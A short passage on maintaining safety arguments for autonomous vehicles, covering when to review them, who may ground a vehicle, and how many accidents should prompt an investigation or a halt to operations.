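Asaadi and colleagues suggest revising the written argument between missions, at fixed points, because people have to read it and be convinced. Numerical confidence can change during a mission. Events such as a failed fallback, a near miss without an alarm or an unannounced model update should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. The team should decide in advance who may take the vehicle out of service after such an event.

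Before release, the team can also set accident limits in the safety argument. At the tolerable rate of 1 accident in 10,000 missions, there is almost a 10% chance of at least one accident in the first 1,000, so a single accident doesn't prove the argument wrong, though it does call for an investigation. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%. After a second accident, the team should stop the vehicles and assume the argument is wrong until it finds out why the accidents happened.
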